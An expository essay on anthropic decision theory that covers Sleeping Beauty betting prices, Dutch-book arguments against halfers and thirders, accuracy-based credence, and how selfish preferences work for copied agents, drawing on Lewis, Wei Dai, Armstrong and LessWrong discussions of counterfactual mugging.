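Suppose an observer learns the highest price that Beauty will pay for Armstrong's coupon, and wants to infer her credence in tails when she wakes. Let t be that credence, and let k be the number of purchases that she thinks her choice should count for if the coin landed tails. She breaks even when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

t × k(1 − x) = (1 − t)x, or x = kt / (1 − t + kt).

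If she cares about her total winnings, k depends on her decision theory. A causal decision theorist counts only the present purchase, so k = 1. An evidential decision theorist also counts the purchase on the other day, so k = 2.

| Credence in tails on waking | Causal (k = 1) | Evidential (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer, 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Thirder, 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 |

A causal thirder and an evidential halfer both pay up to 2/3, the price Beauty would have chosen on Sunday if every purchase counted. This is why Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, argues that causal decision theorists should favour the approach that leads to 1/3 for heads, and evidential decision theorists the one that leads to 1/2. An observer can infer from a price of 2/3 that kt/(1 − t) = 2, but not the values of k and t. A price of 1/2 is just as ambiguous, since it could come from a causal halfer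 who maximises money or from someone who averages over wakings.

Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb made the general point in *When betting odds and credences come apart* (2006), where they denied that credences must follow betting odds in this case. They were replying to Christopher Hitchcock's argument that Beauty's fair betting odds show her credence in heads to be 1/3. The two can differ even without amnesia. Suppose someone offers you the coupon on an ordinary coin toss but warns you that the machine will charge you twice and pay you twice if the coin lands tails. You should buy at any price below 2/3, even though your credence in tails is still 1/2.

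Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, found Bradley and Leitgeb's criticism of Hitchcock unconvincing, although they had serious worries of their own about whether Hitchcock's argument works.

### Hitchcock's bets against the halfer

Hitchcock's argument uses a Dutch strategy, which writers on Sleeping Beauty usually call a *Dutch book*. Conitzer's *Sleeping Beauty and games of imperfect recall* presents the argument with the following amounts.

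| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet made on Sunday | −12 | +13 |
| Bet made at each waking | +11 | −10 on Monday, −10 on Tuesday |
| Total | −1 | −7 |

Everyone should take the Sunday bet, which has an expected value of 0.5. A halfer who counts only the present bet also takes the waking bet, because she values it at ½ × 11 − ½ × 10 = 0.5. She then loses money however the coin lands. A causal thirder values the waking bet at (1/3) × 11 − (2/3) × 10 = −3 and turns it down. An evidential halfer also turns it down, because she expects to lose 20 on tails and so values the bet at −4.5. The sure loss from Hitchcock's bets therefore depends on the halfer's decision theory as well as her credence of 1/2.

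A causal halfer can defend accepting such bets. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, a 2008 blog post, Wolfgang Schwarz considers a bet that costs $40 at each waking and pays $100 if the coin landed heads. If Beauty would accept on the other day, accepting now gives her an expected total of −$10 and refusing gives −$20. If she would refuse on the other day, the totals are $10 and $0. Accepting now is $10 better in both cases, even though accepting at both wakings is worth $10 less than refusing at both. Schwarz compares this to a prisoner's dilemma against one's own clone, in which each player makes the best choice available and both end up worse off. On this view, Beauty is rational to accept because she controls only one waking, even though she would prefer to refuse at both.

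This case closely resembles the absent-minded driver, as a reader of the post noticed. When the driver divided the probability of each trip equally among its junctions, as a halfer does with wakings, the best plan failed his check on single acts. A causal halfer can therefore keep Schwarz's defence, but she must accept that she will regularly depart from the plan she would have chosen on Sunday. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the credence of 1/2 in the opposite way, by arguing that causal decision theory doesn't suit this problem.

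### Sure losses for other agents

Evidential thirders are also open to exploitation. Such an agent will pay up to 80p for Armstrong's coupon, so if it is priced at 75p, she buys it at every waking. She then loses 75p on heads and gains 50p on tails. If she also accepts a Sunday bet that pays her 64p on heads and costs her 60p on tails, she loses 11p overall on heads and 10p on tails.

Evidential halfers are also open to a Dutch book, although they seem safer. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, found a variant that works against them, using rooms of different colours. A simple case of this kind works as follows.

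1. The experimenters wake Beauty on both days, however the coin lands. After tails, one room is white and the other black, in random order. After heads, one room is white or black, chosen at random, and the other is grey.
2. In a white or black room, they offer her a bet that gains 10 on tails and loses 30 on heads.
3. On Sunday, they offer her a bet that gains 26 on heads and loses 24 on tails.

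Halfers and thirders agree about this case because Beauty wakes twice however the coin lands. She sees a white room on every tails run but on only half of the heads runs, so in a white room her credence in tails should be 2/3. An evidential decision theorist may reason that whatever she does in a white room she would also do in a black one, since the two situations are symmetric. She then values the bet at (2/3) × 20 − (1/3) × 30, or about 3.3, and accepts. Her total is 26 − 30 = −4 after heads and −24 + 20 = −4 after tails.

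She has counted the second waking twice, first by raising her credence in tails from 1/2 to 2/3 and then by doubling the payoff for tails. As Conitzer stresses, the argument works only if her choice in a white room is evidence of what she does in a black one. If it isn't, she values the bet at −3.3 and refuses it.

Sources disagree about whether a causal thirder is safe from bets of this kind. Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, argues that thirders are safe, and Conitzer's slides agree about causal thirders. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, disagrees. A thirder would accept a Sunday bet that pays $8 on heads and loses $7 on tails. On Monday, with credence 2/3 in tails, she would accept another that loses $9 on heads and pays $6 on tails. Together, the two bets lose her $1 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

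The obvious objection is that an offer made only on Monday tells her what day it is. Schwarz therefore changes the second bet so that she can say "deal" at any waking, but after tails it takes effect only if she says it on both days, and then only once. Let c be her credence that, if the coin landed tails, she says it at the other waking. Saying "deal" now is worth

(1/3) × (−9) + (2/3) × c × 6 = 4c − 3,

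so she should say it if c is above 3/4. If she expects to refuse on the other day, however, refusing now is also right. The bet therefore exploits only thirders who already expect to accept it.

A Beauty who judges every bet on Sunday, as part of a plan, avoids all these losses. If her utility is the sum of her winnings, she accepts only bets whose total payoff over the run has an expected value of at least zero, with heads and tails equally likely. All the bets together then also have an expected value of at least zero, so she can't lose on both heads and tails. She turns down Schwarz's second bet, for example, because saying "deal" at every waking has an expected value of ½ × (−9) + ½ × 6 = −1.5.

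Draper and Pust's own sure-loss argument avoids the question of how many bets to count. On Sunday, Beauty pays $50 for a ticket worth $100 if the coin lands tails. On Monday, the experimenters tell her what day it is and offer her a ticket worth $100 if the coin landed heads. A halfer of Lewis's kind now has credence 2/3 in heads, so she will pay $60 for it. She has then paid $110 for two tickets, exactly one of which wins, so she loses $10 however the coin landed. There is only one waking bet, so it makes no difference whether she is a causal or an evidential decision theorist. But the argument doesn't work against double halfers, whose credence in heads is still 1/2 on Monday and who won't pay more than $50 for the second ticket.

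### Credence as a question about evidence

Armstrong thinks the failure of these arguments to decide between 1/3 and 1/2 is one of the strongest reasons to consider ordinary probability the wrong tool for such cases. Schwarz draws a different lesson, distinguishing how strongly Beauty's evidence supports heads from how she should revise the credence she had on Sunday.

On the first question he sides with the thirders. The rules of the experiment alone give equal support to the four combinations of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday. Being awake rules out the combination of heads and Tuesday and leaves the other three equally supported, so the evidence supports heads to degree 1/3. Someone who thinks credence should always match present evidence can conclude that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3.

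Schwarz doesn't think so, because an agent's earlier beliefs should also constrain her later ones. He asks which credence Beauty should plan on Sunday to have when she wakes, if all she wants is for it to be accurate. We can measure inaccuracy by the squared distance from the truth. A credence of h in heads then has an inaccuracy of (1 − h)² after heads and h² at each waking after tails. If every waking counts, she should minimise

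½(1 − h)² + ½ × 2h²,

which gives h = 1/3. If she averages over the wakings in each run, she should minimise ½(1 − h)² + ½h², which gives h = 1/2. The choice is the same one that set the price of the coupon, so an appeal to accuracy can't replace a view about how to count wakings.

Schwarz argues for averaging accuracy, rather than adding it up, with a case that involves no forgetting. Fred lives on a planet with two moons. Tonight a machine will scan and destroy his body and rebuild it on the first moon, and if a fair coin lands tails, it will build a second copy on the other moon. If we add up the accuracy of everyone who wakes, Fred should plan to wake with credence 2/3 in tails, although he will learn nothing about the coin. By the same reasoning, anyone undecided about a theory on which people constantly split into copies should become more and more confident of it without new evidence.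 Schwarz finds this implausible and concludes that Beauty should wake with credence 1/2 in heads, even though her evidence supports 1/3, because she has to allow for the chance that she has lost information.

Ackermans argues against Lewis's position with a thought experiment. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early on both mornings, in which she can reason perfectly well but can't tell what day it is. Nothing she knows in the dream bears on the coin, so by Lewis's own principle her credence in heads is still 1/2. Part of that 1/2 is her credence that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. When the experimenters wake her, she can rule that possibility out, so her credence in heads must fall below 1/2. If in the dream she also thinks the two days are equally likely whether the coin landed heads or tails, she gives each of the four combinations of day and coin result a credence of 1/4, and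 her credence in heads after waking is 1/3.

Ackermans concedes that the argument fails for the version of the story that Schwarz uses, in which the experimenters erase Beauty's memory of Monday only after tails. In that version, a Beauty who dreamed on Tuesday after heads would remember Monday. A halfer could also object that the original Beauty doesn't dream, but she can still work out what she would have concluded if she had, and it is hard to see why she should ignore that conclusion.

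Schwarz's rule averages over every later moment at which Beauty first applies the rule she chose on Sunday, including Wednesday if she wakes then with no memory of the experiment. Ackermans calculates that it therefore recommends a credence in heads of 1/2 in Schwarz's version, 1/3 in Lewis's and 3/7 in Elga's, even though the versions differ only in what Beauty will remember later. The result is worse if, after tails, the experimenters wake her on a million days, erasing her memory each time, and tell her the date on all but the first two. When she wakes without being told the date, Schwarz's rule makes her almost certain of heads.

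Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over wakings that Beauty can't tell apart, which restores a credence of 1/2 in heads in every version. But if she also cares how accurate she will be after learning that it is Monday, and gives that equal weight, the best credence falls to about 0.42, though the exact figure depends on how she measures accuracy. Halfers who reject this change must explain why only her first credence on waking should matter.

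Nobody in this exchange appeals to what Beauty wants from the bets, and changing what she wants wouldn't help either side. In Elga's version, a Beauty with final-memory utility is indifferent to buying the coupon of discomfort and pleasure at every price, so we can't infer her credence from her choices. When she wakes, she can still wonder whether the coin landed heads, and her evidence bears on the answer exactly as it would if she had bet money on it.

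## Stating selfish preferences for an agent that will be copied

Beauty could put a price on the coupon because her Monday and Tuesday selves agreed about which results were better, as the two copies did in the vaccine game. Selfish copies don't agree about which results are better. Suppose a machine duplicates Nora while she sleeps, the two Noras wake in rooms 1 and 2, and each wants the only bar of chocolate for herself. They can both know every fact about the building, including which of them will get the bar, and still prefer different results.

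No utility function defined on worlds alone can represent both Noras' preferences. If w₁ is the world where room 1 gets the chocolate and w₂ the world where room 2 does, the preferences of the Nora in room 1 require u(w₁) > u(w₂), and those of the Nora in room 2 require u(w₂) > u(w₁). We could give them separate functions, one mentioning room 1 and the other room 2, but then they would no longer be exact copies. Armstrong's example is two nationalists who live in different countries and both believe in "my country right or wrong". Their preferences have the same wording but favour different outcomes. If we replace "my country" with each country's name, the nationalists are no longer identical.

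### Utility over centred worlds

In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) treats a desire like Nora's as a desire to have a certain property, such as being the one who gets the chocolate. He uses the example of two gods, who know everything except which of them they are, to show that such desires go beyond desires about the world. Even if both gods are delighted with their world and want to live in no other, one of them might still want to be the god on the tallest mountain.

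To allow for this, we define utility on centred worlds. Let u(w, i) be the utility of being individual i in world w, which for a purely selfish agent is how well things go for i. The expected utility of option a is then

U(a) = Σ P(w, i | a) u(w, i).

Lewis says that decision theory changes "very little" as a result. His example is Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library. Lingens has worked out that he is either on the sixth floor at Stanford, where the way out is down, or on a low floor of the Widener Library, where it is up. He also knows that each place has a lost amnesiac. If his credence that he is the one at Stanford is 0.7, going down gets him out with probability 0.7. Both possibilities can belong to the same world, so a probability distribution over worlds alone couldn't determine the 0.7. *'Chooser Dependant' Preferences, and Attitudes de se* applies Lewis's theory similarly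 in economics, to preferences that depend on who is choosing.

Lewis's scheme gives an agent no way to rank worlds in which it never exists, because the marked individual in u(w, i) has to exist. Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, objects that people do rank such worlds. He would much rather his parents had lived happily without children than that kidnappers had killed them before he was conceived. A selfish agent may not care either way, but it still has to assign these worlds a utility if its calculation includes them.

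### Three designs for a selfish agent

Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011) lists three ways to build a selfish agent:

- A *perception-determined* agent scores only what it will perceive itself, as AIXI does.
- A *fixed-description* agent has a world-determined utility function that never changes. It contains a detailed description of the agent, written in when the agent was created, and scores how things go for whoever fits.
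- A *narrowing* agent has a world-determined utility function that changes. It starts out caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

In earlier sections, perception-determined utility had the form v(o(x)), and each outcome x had a single perceiver. If x contains two copies, o also has to specify whose perceptions count, so this design needs centred worlds. The other two designs replace the centre with a description or with a record of observations.

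### One unit for me or two for my copy

In the comments, Wei Dai gives a case on which the designs differ. Someone is about to copy you. Afterwards, one of the two copies will choose between A, 1 unit of pleasure for itself, and B, 2 units for the other copy.

Suppose A gives the chooser 1 unit and B gives the other copy 2. Before the copying, you have an even chance of being either, so A is worth ½ × 1 = ½ to you, B is worth ½ × 2 = 1, and you want the chooser to pick B. But a selfish chooser knows that it is the chooser, so A is worth 1 to it, B is worth 0, and it picks A. You would sacrifice up to ½ a unit beforehand to bind the chooser to B, and the chooser would then sacrifice up to 1 unit to be free to pick A.

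| Agent | Before copying | Chooser, once it knows its role | Reverses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception-determined | A ½, B 1 | A 1, B 0 | Yes |
| Narrowing | A 1, B 2 | A 1, B 0 | Yes |
| Fixed description that fits both copies | A 1, B 2 | A 1, B 2 | No |
| Fixed description that fits only the original body | A if the chooser has that body, otherwise B | The same | No |

The perception-determined agent reverses because its credence that it is the chooser rises from ½ to 1, while its utility function stays the same. The narrowing agent reverses because its utility function changes. It cares about both copies as long as they have made the same observations. When the experimenter tells one copy that it is the chooser, that copy has observed something the other hasn't, so it stops caring about the other.

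A fixed-description agent never reverses, but it may not stay selfish. Suppose the description fits only the copy in the original body, and either copy is equally likely to be the chooser. The best plan is to pick A in the original body and B in the new one, which is worth

½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5.

Both copies will carry out this plan. The copy in the new body gives up 1 unit of its own pleasure to give someone else 2 units, because its utility function doesn't include its own pleasure.

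A narrowing agent that can rewrite itself has a reason to freeze its present values, which turns it into a fixed-description agent. If it does this before being copied, the chooser will pick B, but if the chooser does it only after learning its role, it will permanently ignore the other copy.

Wei Dai notes that a human might instead decide it was a mistake to let observations change their values, and rewind their values to an earlier state. But someone who rewinds their values to before their first observation cares about everyone and is no longer selfish. Wei Dai doesn't say whether people should freeze their values, rewind them or leave them as they are.

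### Counterfactual mugging

Wei Dai originally tested whether an agent would keep its own design by using *counterfactual mugging*, the coin-toss offer that Nesov used against the independence axiom. A predictor called Omega asks you for $100 if the coin lands tails, and pays you $10,000 if it lands heads and you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a plan to pay therefore has an expected value of $4,950.

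To show how a perception-determined agent responds, Wei Dai imagined a simplified AIXI with only two hypotheses, heads and tails, each with probability ½. When it learns that the coin landed tails, it discards the heads hypothesis and refuses to pay. Before the toss, it would have spent up to $4,950 to become an agent that pays. Nesov doubted that the full AIXI could be given the problem, since its hypotheses are programs that generate percepts, and it isn't clear which percepts would explain Omega's offer to it.

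A narrowing agent also refuses. On seeing tails, it stops caring about the version of itself that would have seen heads.

A fixed-description agent pays only if it also has the right decision theory. Wei Dai had in mind *updateless decision theory*, which follows the plan that looked best under the agent's initial probabilities, whatever the agent observes later. *Another attempt to explain UDT* says that your decision affects both the heads universe and the tails universe, which have equal weight. But an agent with the same fixed utility function that updates on seeing tails gives heads a probability of 0, so it also refuses to pay.

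Counterfactual mugging therefore tests both whether an agent updates and whether it is selfish. The copying case is a better test of selfishness. Both copies really exist, so a fixed utility function that counts them equally favours B whether or not the agent updates. Wei Dai offered the copying case after a reader said that counterfactual mugging seemed to have no right answer and asked whether it was the only objection to perception-determined agents.

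Nesov's post *Counterfactual Mugging* sets out the case for refusing to give Omega $100. The coin has landed tails, so Omega was never going to give you $10,000, and you will never meet it again. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports that causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing. Another version of that entry adds that people generally agree you should commit beforehand to paying if you can, and disagree only about what to do if you haven't. Someone who defends refusing can therefore admit that they would have gained by being a different kind of agent, but deny that this gives them a reason to pay now.

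One LessWrong commenter added to the case for refusing by imagining a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose you will meet this predictor with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p. Refusers gain an average of 10,000p dollars and payers gain an average of 4,950(1 − p), so refusers do better if p is above about 0.33. Whether an agent should want to be a payer therefore depends on which predictors it expects to meet.

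Chris Leong and a LessWrong user called cousin_it independently proposed a symmetric version that challenges people who refuse to pay in the original problem. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other result. People who always pay end up $9,900 ahead, and people who always refuse get nothing. But someone who refuses in the original problem can consistently pay here, because their payment is strong evidence that they would also have paid on the other result, and they receive the $10,000 themselves.

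### What selfish copies should pay for a coupon

The same difficulty arises in pricing Armstrong's coupon, which pays 1 on tails. A machine creates one person on heads and two on tails, in separate cells. People who value the total of everyone's winnings should pay up to 2/3 for the coupon, and people who value the average should pay up to 1/2. The difficulty is in deciding how much selfish people should pay.

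Armstrong first answered 1/2, by analogy between selfish utility and average utility. If everyone who exists receives 1, a selfish person's utility and the average both rise by 1, while the total rises by 2 after tails.

In *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* (2014), a LessWrong user called Beluga argued for 2/3 by adding gnomes to the story.

1. Before the toss, there is already a gnome in each of the two cells. If the coin lands heads, a person appears in only one of the cells.
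2. A gnome doesn't know which cell it is in. It therefore has a ¼ chance of heads with a person in its cell, a ¼ chance of heads with an empty cell, and a ½ chance of tails with a person in its cell.
3. If a person appears, the gnome adopts that person's goals. Its credence in tails is then ½ ÷ ¾ = 2/3, so it advises paying up to 2/3.
4. The person now has the same goals as the gnome and knows nothing that the gnome doesn't, so the person should take the advice.

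The gnome exists however the coin lands, so its credence comes from ordinary updating and doesn't depend on any theory of self-location.

Beluga noticed that gnomes can also give bad advice. Suppose the people want to maximise everyone's total winnings. A gnome that sees a person, gives tails a credence of 2/3 and counts two purchases on tails will recommend paying up to 4/5, but the best plan is to pay at most 2/3. Another user, lackofcheese, explained the error in the comments on *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*. A gnome in an empty cell has no goals, but people who care about the total would care about what happens in the other cell. A gnome's advice is reliable only if it and the person value every world the same way, including the world where the cell is empty.

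Whether that condition holds for selfish people is disputed. The gnome gives the empty cell a score of 0, but the person it might have advised doesn't exist in that world. In the same comments, Beluga defended an egoist who rejects the gnome's score. This egoist sees no reason to identify with whoever would have been in the same cell if the coin had landed the other way. The egoist would pay Omega, because both possible versions of themselves share a past. But people whom the machine has just created have no past to share, so in that case the egoist would pay no more than 1/2 for the coupon.

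Armstrong suggested dropping the gnomes, and later in 2014 concluded that the answer depends on what the agent values. The 2017 version of his paper calls the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and shows how two selfish Beauties would evaluate buying the coupon for x.

| World | Probability | Physically selfish Beauty | Psychologically selfish Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Beauty exists | ¼ | −x | −x |
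| Heads, Snow White exists | ¼ | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | ½ | 1 − x | 1 − x |

The physically selfish Beauty cares only about that one individual, so the plan to buy is worth

¼ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − ¾x,

and she pays up to 2/3. The psychologically selfish Beauty also cares about whoever exists in her place after heads. Her plan is worth ½ − x, so she pays up to 1/2. The whole disagreement comes from the middle row, which describes a world where Beauty never exists. Lewis's centred worlds leave her score there blank, as Nolan's objection implies. If she counts Snow White's loss at a fraction f of her own, she pays up to 2/(3 + f).

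lackofcheese objected that a selfish person who pays 1/2 would switch to 2/3 on learning which cell they were in, even though the cell makes no difference to the payoff. Armstrong replied that this happens only to someone who averages over the people they might be while ignoring heads worlds in which they don't exist. The psychologically selfish Beauty counts those worlds. If she ranks plans, her price is 1/2 whichever cell she learns she is in.

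### Whether appealing to values solves the problem

In the 2017 paper, Armstrong says that selfishness is "not a stable concept", because agents that can change their definition of it will have a motive to do so. In ordinary life, each person has only one future self at any time, and the two definitions agree, so we can't use ordinary usage to decide which applies to copies. Armstrong would also work out who counts as the same person from what an agent cares about, rather than the reverse, as is usual.

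This settles what each Beauty in the table should pay. It helps less when someone doesn't know which Beauty they resemble. They now have to ask how much they care about each of these people instead of which one they might be, and that may be no easier.

Armstrong took a similar approach in an earlier post, *Subjective anticipation as a decision process*. Someone facing duplication should ask how many chocolate bars a particular future person would have to receive to make it worth giving up one now, rather than whether they will be that person. Armstrong admits that this locates the problem but doesn't instantly solve it. One commenter replied that updateless decision theory "mostly pushes the problem under the rug". People know that they want chocolate in their own future, but the theory also requires them to decide whether an extra copy with slightly worse chocolate makes them better or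 worse off.

An advantage of the chocolate question is that people can answer it by making a choice. Suppose a teleporter will destroy your body and build an exact copy elsewhere, and you would give up one bar now only if the copy got at least two. Then you value the copy's chocolate half as much as your own. If you felt the same about Snow White, f would be ½ and your price for the coupon would be 2/3.5, or about 0.57.

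But Snow White isn't your successor, and Beauty can't make any choices in a world where she doesn't exist. Apart from bets like the coupon, it is hard to think of a choice that would show how much Beauty cares about what happens there. If her price is our only evidence for f, we can't use f to work out what she should pay. Armstrong's conclusion therefore helps with teleporters, but for the people the machine creates it nearly restates the question.

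### Pointing at oneself

Wei Dai thought that humans couldn't be fixed-description agents from the start, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves. One reader thought human selfishness was easy to explain, since your nerves let you feel only your own pleasures and pains. Wei Dai replied that this describes a perception-determined agent and has all the problems of one.

Nesov answered that caring about yourself requires only a pointer to yourself, not a description. A program can store the position of some data on a disk without describing the data. That position refers to the right data as long as it stays on the same computer, even if someone moves the computer to another room. Similarly, "me" can refer to whichever person's brain contains the thought.

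Lewis's theory fits this well. He doubted that even David Hume knew all the properties that distinguished him from every other possible person, but Hume could still want things for himself. *Primitive Self-Ascription* (2015) stresses that for Lewis, ascribing a property to yourself is a basic relation and not a special case of ascribing it to someone.

A pointer explains how people can be selfish without knowing much about themselves, but it doesn't stop the reversal. If someone duplicates the whole computer, the stored number on each machine refers to that machine's own disk. Likewise, each copy's "me" refers to that copy, so the chooser picks A.

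To prevent this, the agent has to replace the pointer before the copying with something that refers to the same people for both copies. Nesov thought that a past brain state could define the self, since an agent can learn about it from memories and records and doesn't need a full description in advance. Suppose Nora decides on Sunday to care about everyone who descends from the brain she has that day, and the machine copies her overnight. Both copies count, so the chooser will pick B. If the chooser instead adopts the rule on Monday, after learning its role, and applies it to its Monday brain, the other copy doesn't count, so the chooser will pick A.
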